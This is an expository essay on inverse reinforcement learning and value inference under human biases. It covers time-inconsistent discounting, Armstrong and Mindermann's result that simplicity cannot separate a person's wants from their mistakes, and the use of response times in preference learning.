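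In one case, the learner observed three lunches, two of doughnuts and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, in the sense that the café had the higher total value before discounting. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, and could explain the trip to the café only as random. When the researchers lowered the amount of randomness the original learner assumed, its probability that the person preferred the café rose above 0.59.

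They had no true reward to compare this with, so they asked people to judge the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for the two routes after seeing the person choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second. In the second experiment, 71 people who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. The learner could represent most of these explanations, and the three leading explanations for each route were the same for people and the learner. In both cases, false beliefs and ordinary tastes ranked above time inconsistency, which explains the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% thought the person preferred the café.

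This last result is weaker than it looks. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. More importantly, agreeing with human judges doesn't show that the model's inference is correct. People may assume that anyone who hesitates between doughnuts and a vegetarian café really wants the café, and they might read the same walk differently if the signs on the two buildings were swapped. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities for further work. They did establish that a learner can draw a sensible conclusion that goes against most of a person's choices, which the standard model can't do.

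### When the correct discount function is not enough

Evans and colleagues' learner had to infer the discount function from a few walks. Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner that knew the person's discount function exactly, knew that the person was naive, and could watch them forever might learn too little about their reward function to act on it.

The gym example shows why. Skalse and Abate give only one reward function for it, but a second could describe someone who likes being a member, finds exercise only mildly unpleasant and gets little out of it.

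| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −2 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 2 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |
| Exercising, as a naive member sees it | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −2 + 2/2 = −1 |
| Buying, as a naive person sees it | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1, since they plan to go home |
| Exercising, with a discount factor of 0.9 | −16 + 27 = 11 | −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 |

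A naive person with either reward function buys the membership 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time, so an observer cannot tell the two reward functions apart, however many choices they see. But an AI system designed to help the person, which discounts exponentially at 0.9 to avoid the person's inconsistency, needs the correct reward function. Under the first, the person should buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9 from the start. Under the second, they should buy it and go home, which is worth 1, because exercising as well would reduce the total to 0.82.

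The second reward function subtracts 28 from the benefit and adds 14 to the reward for exercising. The two changes cancel for someone who halves the value of everything one step away. They don't cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, because the lost benefit then counts for 25.2 rather than 14. The café detour in the previous section worked the same way, but there the learner had the wrong discount factor for the person. In the gym example, the learner has the right discount function and runs into trouble when it replaces that function with a better one.

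These two reward functions are not the only candidates. If j is the value of the benefit, the reward for exercising must be −1 − j/2 to produce the observed behaviour, and there is always a matching value for buying. With a discount factor of 0.9, exercising is the right advice for a member whenever j is above 2.5, but the learner cannot determine whether j is 2 or 30.

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 6 and 7 describe this ambiguity exactly for sophisticated and naive people. In each situation, behaviour reveals the differences between the values the person assigns to the available actions, but it stays the same if all those values shift equally. Skalse and Abate call the reward functions that remain possible sophisticated or naive potential shaping of the true one, by analogy with ordinary potential shaping, which leaves an exponential discounter's best behaviour unchanged. The ordinary kind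 is harmless because the same discount factor applies when the person chooses and when the AI system does. In the gym example, the only value that shifts is the one for the final step, where a person who has exercised enjoys the benefits and has nothing left to choose.

Theorem 8 shows that if the person's discount function differs from the AI system's at even one delay that can occur, then there is some environment in which the person's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous. Every possible true reward there has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the system. If the two functions differ at the first step of delay, Theorem 9 extends this result to every environment where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some later situation, which is nearly all environments. Both theorems assume tasks that end after a limited number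 of steps. They also cover resolute people, unlike the exact description in Theorems 6 and 7.

One possible fix is to let the AI system keep the person's own discount function. If it also planned naively, it would buy a membership and go home, which would be right by its own standard. It could instead be resolute and carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Moghimi and colleagues show that its decisions must then depend on how much time has passed as well as on the current situation. A resolute planner still behaves differently under the two reward functions. It exercises under the first, but under the second it buys the membership and goes home, because exercising would reduce the plan's value from 1 to about 0.67.

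As with the café, how much this matters depends on whether anyone is likely to have the rival reward function, and most people would guess that a gym member gets something out of exercise. Following the second reward function when the first is true also loses far more (9.9) than the opposite mistake (0.18). A learner that gave the first reward function even a 2% chance would therefore do better to recommend exercise. But that 2% is a prior belief about people, and Skalse and Abate are right that behaviour alone doesn't supply it.

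Observing behaviour in more than one setting can help distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose the gym's benefit came two steps after exercising instead of one. For a member with the first reward function, exercising would now seem worth −16 + 30/3 = −6, and they would exercise on about one occasion in 400. With the second, it would seem worth −2 + 2/3, or about −1.3, and they would still exercise 21% of the time. Purchases would distinguish the two more conveniently. With the first reward function, the plan to exercise would no longer look worthwhile when the person decides whether to buy a membership, so they would buy one 27% of the time instead of 73%. With the second, they would keep buying at the old rate because they never planned to exercise.

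The learner could also calculate j directly. The perceived value of exercising is the reward for exercising plus j/2 when the delay is short, or plus j/3 when it is long. The difference is j/6, which is 5 for the first reward function and 1/3 for the second.

This works only if exercise and its benefits are worth the same to the person whatever the delay. If the learner allowed the two versions of the gym to have unrelated rewards, it would again have an unknown j for each. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that combines several environments to reduce ambiguity, but it assumes exponential discounting. For someone with a curved discount function, an experimenter would want to vary the delay and change as little else as possible. An app that only records clicks will rarely have such data.

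### Whether present bias is a mistake

So far the learner has treated the person's discount function as a fault to remove. Ericson and Laibson call the general pattern "present-focused preferences" rather than "present bias", because calling it a bias assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. They describe a range of theories that predict impatience about the present and patience about the future. These theories differ about what, if anything, has gone wrong, and therefore about what an AI system should do for the gym member who wants to go home.

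Some choices that look time-inconsistent involve no change in preferences. In temptation models, resisting an attractive option within reach is a psychological strain, so a person who would exercise anyway may still want to remove the option of a nap. A learner that scores only what people end up doing would miss this strain, which makes exercising next to a comfortable sofa worse for such a person than exercising without one. To help them, the system would have to keep the temptation out of sight.

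In other models, the person is sensibly allowing for risk. Suppose half of all promises are perfectly safe and half have a 50% chance of lapsing each month, and nobody can tell them apart. The chance that a promise still holds is 75% after one month, 62.5% after two and about 56% after three. A person who cares only about the chance of being paid would discount the first month by 25% and the third by only 10%, which looks hyperbolic but would need no correction. Ericson and Laibson note, however, that this kind of risk can't explain reversals, because a promise that has lasted a month is more likely to be a safe one, so the person becomes more patient over time. Uncertainty about when a payment will arrive can produce reversals.

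#### Mistakes in the calculation

Hyperbolic choices may also come from the difficulty of calculating discounted values. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and then equivalent payments without the delay, such as $50 reduced by 4% 12 times and paid immediately. The second task has a correct answer, which follows an exponential curve, and any other answer loses money.

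People made hyperbolic choices in both tasks. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the shrinking task, it fell by 4.8 points for each additional 12 rounds, so the pattern was 86% as strong even though nobody had to wait. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking task gave a β of 0.85, which economists would normally take as clear evidence of present bias. People who did badly at one task also tended to give similar answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

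Two further tests support this. In a separate group facing real or hypothetical delays, the pattern was a tenth as strong in answers that people were sure of and repeated consistently as in the rest. The pattern became stronger when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic puzzles and set a 25-second limit.

Enke and colleagues explain the shape of the curve but not the reversals. The direct test for a reversal is to delay both payments by the same amount and see whether people become more patient. They did, and the implied annual rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. People who were unsure of their answers were no more likely to show this change. In the shrinking task, the effect went the other way. So some present bias remains, but it is much smaller than the curve suggests.

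A learner that took its discount function from choices about money could therefore correct for a bias much larger than the real one. Suppose it knows that the benefits of exercise are worth 30 and sees that the member values exercising at −1 overall. If it believes that the member gives the benefits half their weight, it infers that the exercise itself is worth −16, and that the total with benefits is 11 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the member really gives the benefits a weight of 0.8, the exercise itself is worth −25 and the total is 2. A slightly larger error could lead the system to push people to do something that isn't good for them.

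It is also unclear how far results about money apply to effort and pleasure. People can save or borrow, so they can spend money before or after it arrives. Enke and colleagues think choices about consumption may be just as hard to calculate, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

#### Information that arrives late

A different mistake comes earlier, when people learn what their options are worth. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) had 226 people choose repeatedly between coloured or patterned shapes. Each choice earned two lots of points. People saw the first lot immediately and the second after their next choice, but both were paid at the end, so they had no reason to care which came first.

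People nonetheless gave the immediate points 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed ones in the first study, and 1.4 times as much in the second. In the first study, they chose correctly 88% of the time when the better shape also had more immediate points, but only 53% when it had fewer. The imbalance grew with practice, and it persisted in people who spent the first 63 rounds watching someone else's choices.

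This is plainly an error, and it could lead anyone for whom exercise means effort today and better health next month to underestimate the benefit. A learner that sees them skipping the gym might attribute this to impatience, when they need a reminder of how much good it did them last time.

Learning to undervalue a benefit can't fully explain reversals, which Cotet and colleagues did not test. Someone who has learned to value the benefit at 15 instead of 30, and who discounts exponentially at 0.9, wants neither to buy the membership nor to exercise as a member. They make the same mistake both times, so their preference doesn't reverse. The link between the imbalance and ordinary impatience is also doubtful. In the first study, people with a stronger imbalance were more impatient when choosing between today and one month from now, but not clearly so over the other periods, and a later study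 found no connection.

#### Patience that comes and goes

The alternative that is most awkward for a learner assumes no inconsistency and possibly no error. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose patience varies at random from one period to the next. The borrower knows this, plans for each case, and carries out the plan, but may overestimate how often they will be patient. If they are sure they will be patient and never are, they behave exactly like a fully naive person with present bias.

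Applied to the gym, the idea shows that the same behaviour need not be a mistake. Suppose that on 27% of occasions a member gives the benefit a weight of 0.9, so that exercising is worth 11 and they exercise. On the other 73% they give it a weight of 0.5 and go home. If they weight the next step at 0.5 when deciding whether to join, buying the membership is worth −1 + 0.5 × 0.27 × 11, or about 0.5. They would be right to buy it for the days when they feel like exercising and right to go home on the others, and they would be no worse than anyone else at predicting their own behaviour.

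The two interpretations lead to opposite conclusions about welfare. Earlier research on credit markets measured borrowers' welfare by the preferences they would have without present bias, and concluded that they borrow too much and repay too late. Chatterjee and Garrett measure it by the patience borrowers actually have in each period. They find that borrowers often consume too late, because lenders design contracts for the patient people their customers expect to become. Their model is theoretical and not tested on data, so it does not establish that real borrowers are like this. But it implies that a learner could predict a person's choices very well and still not know whether to protect them from their impatience or respect it.

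Better data would rule out some explanations for time-inconsistent choices. If people miscalculate, they should become more consistent when an app does the calculation for them. If they have underestimated a delayed benefit, a record of past benefits should change their choices. People who know they are present-biased may pay to restrict their options, while people whose patience varies would usually want to keep their options open. But Ericson and Laibson warn that such commitments are rare in practice, and that uncertainty about the future can make them unattractive even to people who fully understand their present bias.

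They also argue that binding choices can't reveal whether a person's preferences really conflict over time. To find out, one would have to ask the person in advance, without holding them to the answer, what they want to do in each circumstance that might arise, including a lazy evening. If they say they would still want to exercise, but sincerely disagree on the evening itself, their preferences conflict. The system's designer must then decide which answer expresses the true reward.

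## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from wants

Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that a designer cannot rely on more data to settle which of a person's conflicting answers is the true one. He simplified the problem as far as he could by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and by requiring only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought nobody knew how to do even this, except in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right.

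The table makes prediction trivial, but a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. In the example of the article and the clip, a perfect model of the person picks the clip on 73% of evenings, just as the person does. To do better, an AI system has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard. Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here, because the right division into wants and errors predicts the same behaviour as a wrong one. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He also doubts that asking what the human brain optimises would identify the right division, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

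The table even includes what the person would say if asked what they want, because speaking is also behaviour. Asking people in advance about every circumstance, as Ericson and Laibson suggest, would therefore add nothing to it.

### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved theorems about this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps R to the person's behaviour, including their errors and biases. The person's policy, π, is what they do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume the learner knows π perfectly from the start, so watching the person for longer cannot eliminate any compatible pair.

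By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The theorem also covers the case where the learner knows the planner. If that planner can produce π, at least one reward function leads it to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour but that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

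| Planner | Reward function | Resulting view of the person | What an AI system would do in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | They want nothing | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake | Copy the person |
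| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they want least | Anything except what the person does |

A sensible description of the person also has an opposite that fits their behaviour equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose the sensible description is that the person values the article more, chooses it in the morning, and gives in to the clip in the evening. In the opposite description, they value the clip more but tend to choose whatever they like less, so they ask for the article in the morning. In the evening, the pull of the clip on the screen overcomes that tendency. An AI system that adopted the opposite description would show them clips.

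### Why simplicity does not help

The reversed view is absurd, but Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule it out. Scientists rely on the razor to choose among the endless theories that fit any set of observations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

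Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Turning a program for the behaviour into a compatible pair also takes only a short addition. The indifferent planner needs an instruction to ignore the reward and output π. The greedy planner needs a loop that compares the actions, with a reward function that checks whether each action matches π. If the shortest program for the behaviour is a million bits long and each addition is 100 bits, every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and the indifferent one takes at most 1,000,100. Negating both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair adds even less, since it takes only two minus signs.

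Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which never has to compute the reward. The two greedy pairs also remain possible if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pairs, and limiting only the reward's complexity does not exclude the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex could still allow a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

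The last step is that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, because nobody can define "sensible" precisely. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation, which the degenerate pairs don't do. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after hearing an argument, so a sensible pair must contain information about the judge as well as about the behaviour.

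This is the weakest part of the argument. If the brain works by computing plans from a reward, a sensible pair can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest explanation of the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the sensible one. Suppose the learner halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. If reversing the sensible pair added ten bits, the learner would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1.

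Wants and mistakes are unlikely to be neatly separated in the brain. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour had twenty interacting parts, someone would still have to decide which parts were wants.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and one can invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negating a reward or applying a planner take little code. For any two languages, program lengths differ by at most a constant, but it can be arbitrarily large. A reviewer of an earlier draft (NeurIPS reviews, 2018) complained that a large constant would put an enormous number of pairs among the "simplest",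 but expected the central claim to survive.

In science the language matters less as evidence accumulates. A wrong theory may start with an advantage of a hundred bits, but its failed predictions eventually outweigh that. Compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so no amount of observation can outweigh the advantage the language gives one of them. More data would not change a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair, or a ratio of 1,000 to 1 against it in a slightly different language. Choosing the language because it favoured sensible views of people would itself be a normative assumption.

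Inferring preferences also differs from science in its purpose. A physicist who could perfectly predict every experiment would have most of what they wanted. Armstrong's *Preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we work out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, and perfectly predicting their behaviour does not achieve that.

### How much a learner can lose

An AI system that cannot identify the person's reward function could try to behave tolerably under every reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show the limits of this strategy by adapting a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The original theorem concerns an agent whose reward signal may be false. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum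 reading. Without further assumptions, the robot can't tell which reading is false, the one in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's biased behaviour replaces the faulty sensor.

The proof compares each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let M and m be the most and least that any behaviour could earn over t steps. A system that earns G has a regret of M − G. Now replace every reward r with 1 − r. The same behaviour earns t − G, and the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is G − m. Adding the two gives

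(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m

whatever the system does. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of M − m or more. If M − m is as large as it can be for any reward function, this is half of the largest regret possible.

In the example, either the article is worth 1 and the clip 0, or the reverse. An app that always shows the article loses nothing in the first case and 1 in the second. Choosing at random loses 0.5 on average in both cases, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result, in which half of the attainable reward is again at risk if the candidate set contains enough reward functions and their opposites.

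The bound describes the worst case and doesn't mean that the app is likely to lose half the value. An app that was 95% sure the article was better would expect to lose only 0.05 by showing it. But that confidence would have to come from something other than the person's behaviour.

### Ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Researchers have long known that behaviour can fit many reward functions, and they have found good remedies for the ordinary kind of ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside differences of scale, which don't affect which behaviour is best, and attribute the remaining ambiguity to a lack of experiments. In their example, an agent on a grid takes the shortest route to square x from wherever it starts. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when this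 adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, y must be worth something to it.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could arrange any environment would need few experiments to measure an agent's rewards. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, to find the best and the worst. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of these gambles halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten rounds narrow every reward to within about a thousandth.

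Real experimenters have less freedom, but a few environments can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that chooses much as the Boltzmann model predicts. Observing the agent in a single environment leaves one unknown number in its reward for every situation. Observing it under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, leaves only an unknown constant, which is the same for every situation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a given set of observations is enough.

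All these methods require the learner to know the planner, as it did in the gym example, where varying the delay helped. Suppose the agent on the grid hates x and y but always chooses the option it likes least. It would move through every maze exactly as if it liked them and chose the best option, and the reward function inferred from its gambles would be the exact opposite of its true one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity that even unlimited experiments may not remove.

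Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from people's decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that behaviour supplies fewer numbers than an economist needs to work out a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, or assume a value for the reward of one option in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards.

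Some assumptions about what people want are easy to accept. In one study, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, though no statistic about serves could prove it.

### How people agree about mistakes

People can often infer what someone is trying to do even when that person fails, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. We do this with seemingly little effort, and we tend to agree about the answer. If behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, how do we manage it?

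Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach similar conclusions, those conclusions may be correct, but they must rest on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that observation did not supply. The argument resembles David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

People could still acquire these assumptions from one another. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a social norm that people learn. A program might learn the norm too. A language model trained on enough human writing can predict that most people would call an evening of watching unplanned clips a lapse. But that prediction is still about behaviour, in this case what people say about lapses. To use it, the program must also assume that people are usually right when they call something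 a mistake.

That assumption takes one sentence to state, and most people would accept it, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears. Disagreement between human judgements is a bigger obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change even with the order of the questions. A designer who relies on human judgement must choose whose judgement to use and under what conditions to collect it.

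Designers may make such choices without noticing. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes something that is "obviously not clickbait". The programmer treats this as an ordinary bug, but fixing it adds the programmer's own values to the filter. The fix works to the extent that users share those values.

### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to test whether a learner that could examine a person's thinking, as well as their behaviour, would still need assumptions. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe she is ahead because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe he is ahead because of his confidence. Either explanation accounts for her call, even though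 the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Alice's decision procedure could settle the question, but only for an observer who already knows which part of it represents her chance of winning. If she estimates that chance from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants him to win. The parts of a brain have no labels showing what they represent. In his talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences could be swapped once the labels were erased.

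Daniel Filan objected at the talk that a preference is not just something in the head that affects decisions. Someone who prefers a thing should, for example, be more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer definition is needed. In his diagram he had assumed only how knowledge, preferences and actions affect one another, which ruled out a huge number of possibilities but still left far too many. Filan's condition would also exclude the reversed reward functions, under which people are less inclined to choose what they prefer. The condition is a normative assumption, though a very mild one.

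### How much one has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that their result is "no reason for despair". Many options lie between assuming that people are rational apart from random noise and assuming only simplicity, and they hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward would let a learner infer the rest from data. They thought an early attempt that started from near-rational behaviour and then adapted to systematic errors was promising. Carroll and colleagues are right that learning a person's biases from behaviour is impossible in general, but the theorem does not establish how much a designer has to assume.

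The assumption needed to separate mistakes from wants may be much simpler than a full description of what people want. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a hypothetical short program that searches an agent's code for one component that scores possible histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the scoring component as the reward function. The program can be far shorter than the reward function it finds, because it only has to recognise a reward function, not contain one.

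The same program would find nothing in a human brain, because the brain has no such neat components. Armstrong hopes a more elaborate version, with some assumptions about how people work, would let AI systems use existing psychological research on biases. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that the first 2% of the work might be hard and the remaining 98% easy. The hard part includes deciding which findings describe a bias and which describe a preference.

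## Assumptions and evidence that let a system learn a person's biases

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, so a learner can discover a person's biases only if it restricts the planners it considers or uses evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as how long the person took to choose and whether they later returned.

### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a system can learn a person's biases given a few assumptions about how the person plans. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This excludes a planner that changes arbitrarily between tasks, but not one that always seeks the worst outcome. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's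 planning is close to optimal.

In the example of the article and the clip, suppose one article and one clip are known to be equally valuable to the person, who picks that clip on 88% of evenings. The evening bonus must then be 2, and the app can subtract it when estimating values from other evening choices, as long as temptation is equally strong each time. Assuming that the person is nearly optimal helps less. It rules out someone who always picks what they like least, but it doesn't settle whether the morning or the evening answers are mistaken, because either error would be equally large.

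Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. Given a map and a reward function, the network outputs the probability of each move from each square. Its structure is modeled on value iteration, a standard method that calculates how good each square is by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. Some of the network's numbers are adjustable, including the assumed chance that a move succeeds. Training can hold the reward function fixed and adjust these numbers until the network's output matches the person's moves. It can also hold the numbers fixed and adjust the reward function, or adjust both.

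In the version with some known rewards, the researchers fitted the planner to 7,000 tasks whose rewards they knew, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal one on 7,000 simulated tasks. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks, relying on the initial training to keep the planner close to optimal.

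The "people" were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One kind planned optimally. The others were naive hyperbolic discounters, sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, planners that looked only a few steps ahead, planners that overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and planners that underestimated it. Each of the six kinds came in versions with and without Boltzmann noise.

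The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred reward function. The table averages scores over the six kinds of people. In the first two columns of scores, the network imitated a standard type of person and did not adapt to the one it was observing. The last column uses an exact planning method that assumes the person is optimal, instead of the network.

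| Simulated people | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns from near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 87% | 75% | 87% | 87% | 96% |
| With noise | 47% | 85% | 92% | 86% | 48% |
| All | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning did best overall because it worked for both noisy and noiseless people, while each fixed assumption worked for only one group. It improved most on the Boltzmann assumption for noisy hyperbolic discounters, who most resemble the gym member. For them, the learner with known rewards scored almost 99%, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed Boltzmann choices.

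In several cases, learning the biases was no better than assuming a fixed model of the person. Without noise, assuming that people act optimally worked as well on average, and slightly better for short-sighted and overconfident people. With noise, the learner with known rewards scored 79% for overconfident people, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 84%. Shah and colleagues suggest that their task was forgiving, because someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route, and a system can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying.

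The exact planner is a stronger alternative to the learners. It scored 96% with naive discounters even though it wrongly treated them as optimal, while the two learners scored 91% and 88%. It failed with noisy people, but the researchers did not try an exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have beaten the learners there too. They concluded that the neural network's imprecise planning hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

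Carroll and colleagues call learning a person's biases difficult even under favourable assumptions, and these results largely support that. The learner had thousands of examples from one unchanging planner in a tiny world, and it still lost at least a tenth of the reward on average. But much of the loss had nothing to do with bias. Even for an optimal person, the learned planners scored 87% and 88%, against 98% for the exact planner. A better network could recover much of that difference.

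The assumptions would be harder to improve. Games and paid experiments can supply tasks in which the person's goal is fairly clear, but the mistakes someone makes at chess may have little in common with those they make in front of a screen at night. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that a person has the same bias across tasks, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

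### How long the person took

Response times can also indicate how strongly a person prefers their choice, because people tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. An app can record these times without asking the person anything more.

Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for the two options starts level and then fluctuates at random, while drifting towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap r. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold on either side. If the threshold is 1, the model gives

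P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average response time = tanh(r) / r

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap doubled. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(r), which leads to the identity that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build on:

r = average choice / average response time

The identity is most useful when the person almost always picks the better option, because a larger gap then hardly changes their choices but still shortens the time they take. With a gap of 2, the person picks the better option in 98.2% of choices and takes 0.48 units of time on average. With a gap of 4, they pick it in 99.97% of choices and take 0.25 units.

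For rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when the estimate also uses response times. Dividing by an estimated average response time would pass any error in that average on to the estimated reward. They therefore designed a training objective in which halving the error in the average cuts its effect on the estimated reward to about a quarter.

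Their method outperformed learning from choices alone in every setting they tried, including one based on a collection of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the experiments show that the method works if people behave like the model but don't test that assumption.

#### When people disagree

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a pool of anonymous people with different preferences. Suppose 30% of people prefer A by 2 and the other 70% prefer B by 0.5. On average, A is better by 0.25. But only about 48% of the choices favour A, so a learner given only the choices ranks B slightly higher. It lacks the response times, which are about half as long for the people who prefer A.

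The new method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on how quickly the person made it. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weighting for which the weighted choices average to the person's true gap, whatever that gap is. The weights depend on the threshold, which the learner can estimate from the quickest choices. Over very short times, random fluctuation matters much more than drift, so the frequency of extremely quick choices depends mainly on how far away the threshold is.

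The estimate provably converges on the population's average preference as data accumulate, even if nobody answers more than one question. The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. It also leaves out the time people need to take in the options before they start weighing them, though an appendix discusses how to adjust for this. That adjustment would matter for feedback on language models, because reading two long answers takes much longer than glancing at two pictures.

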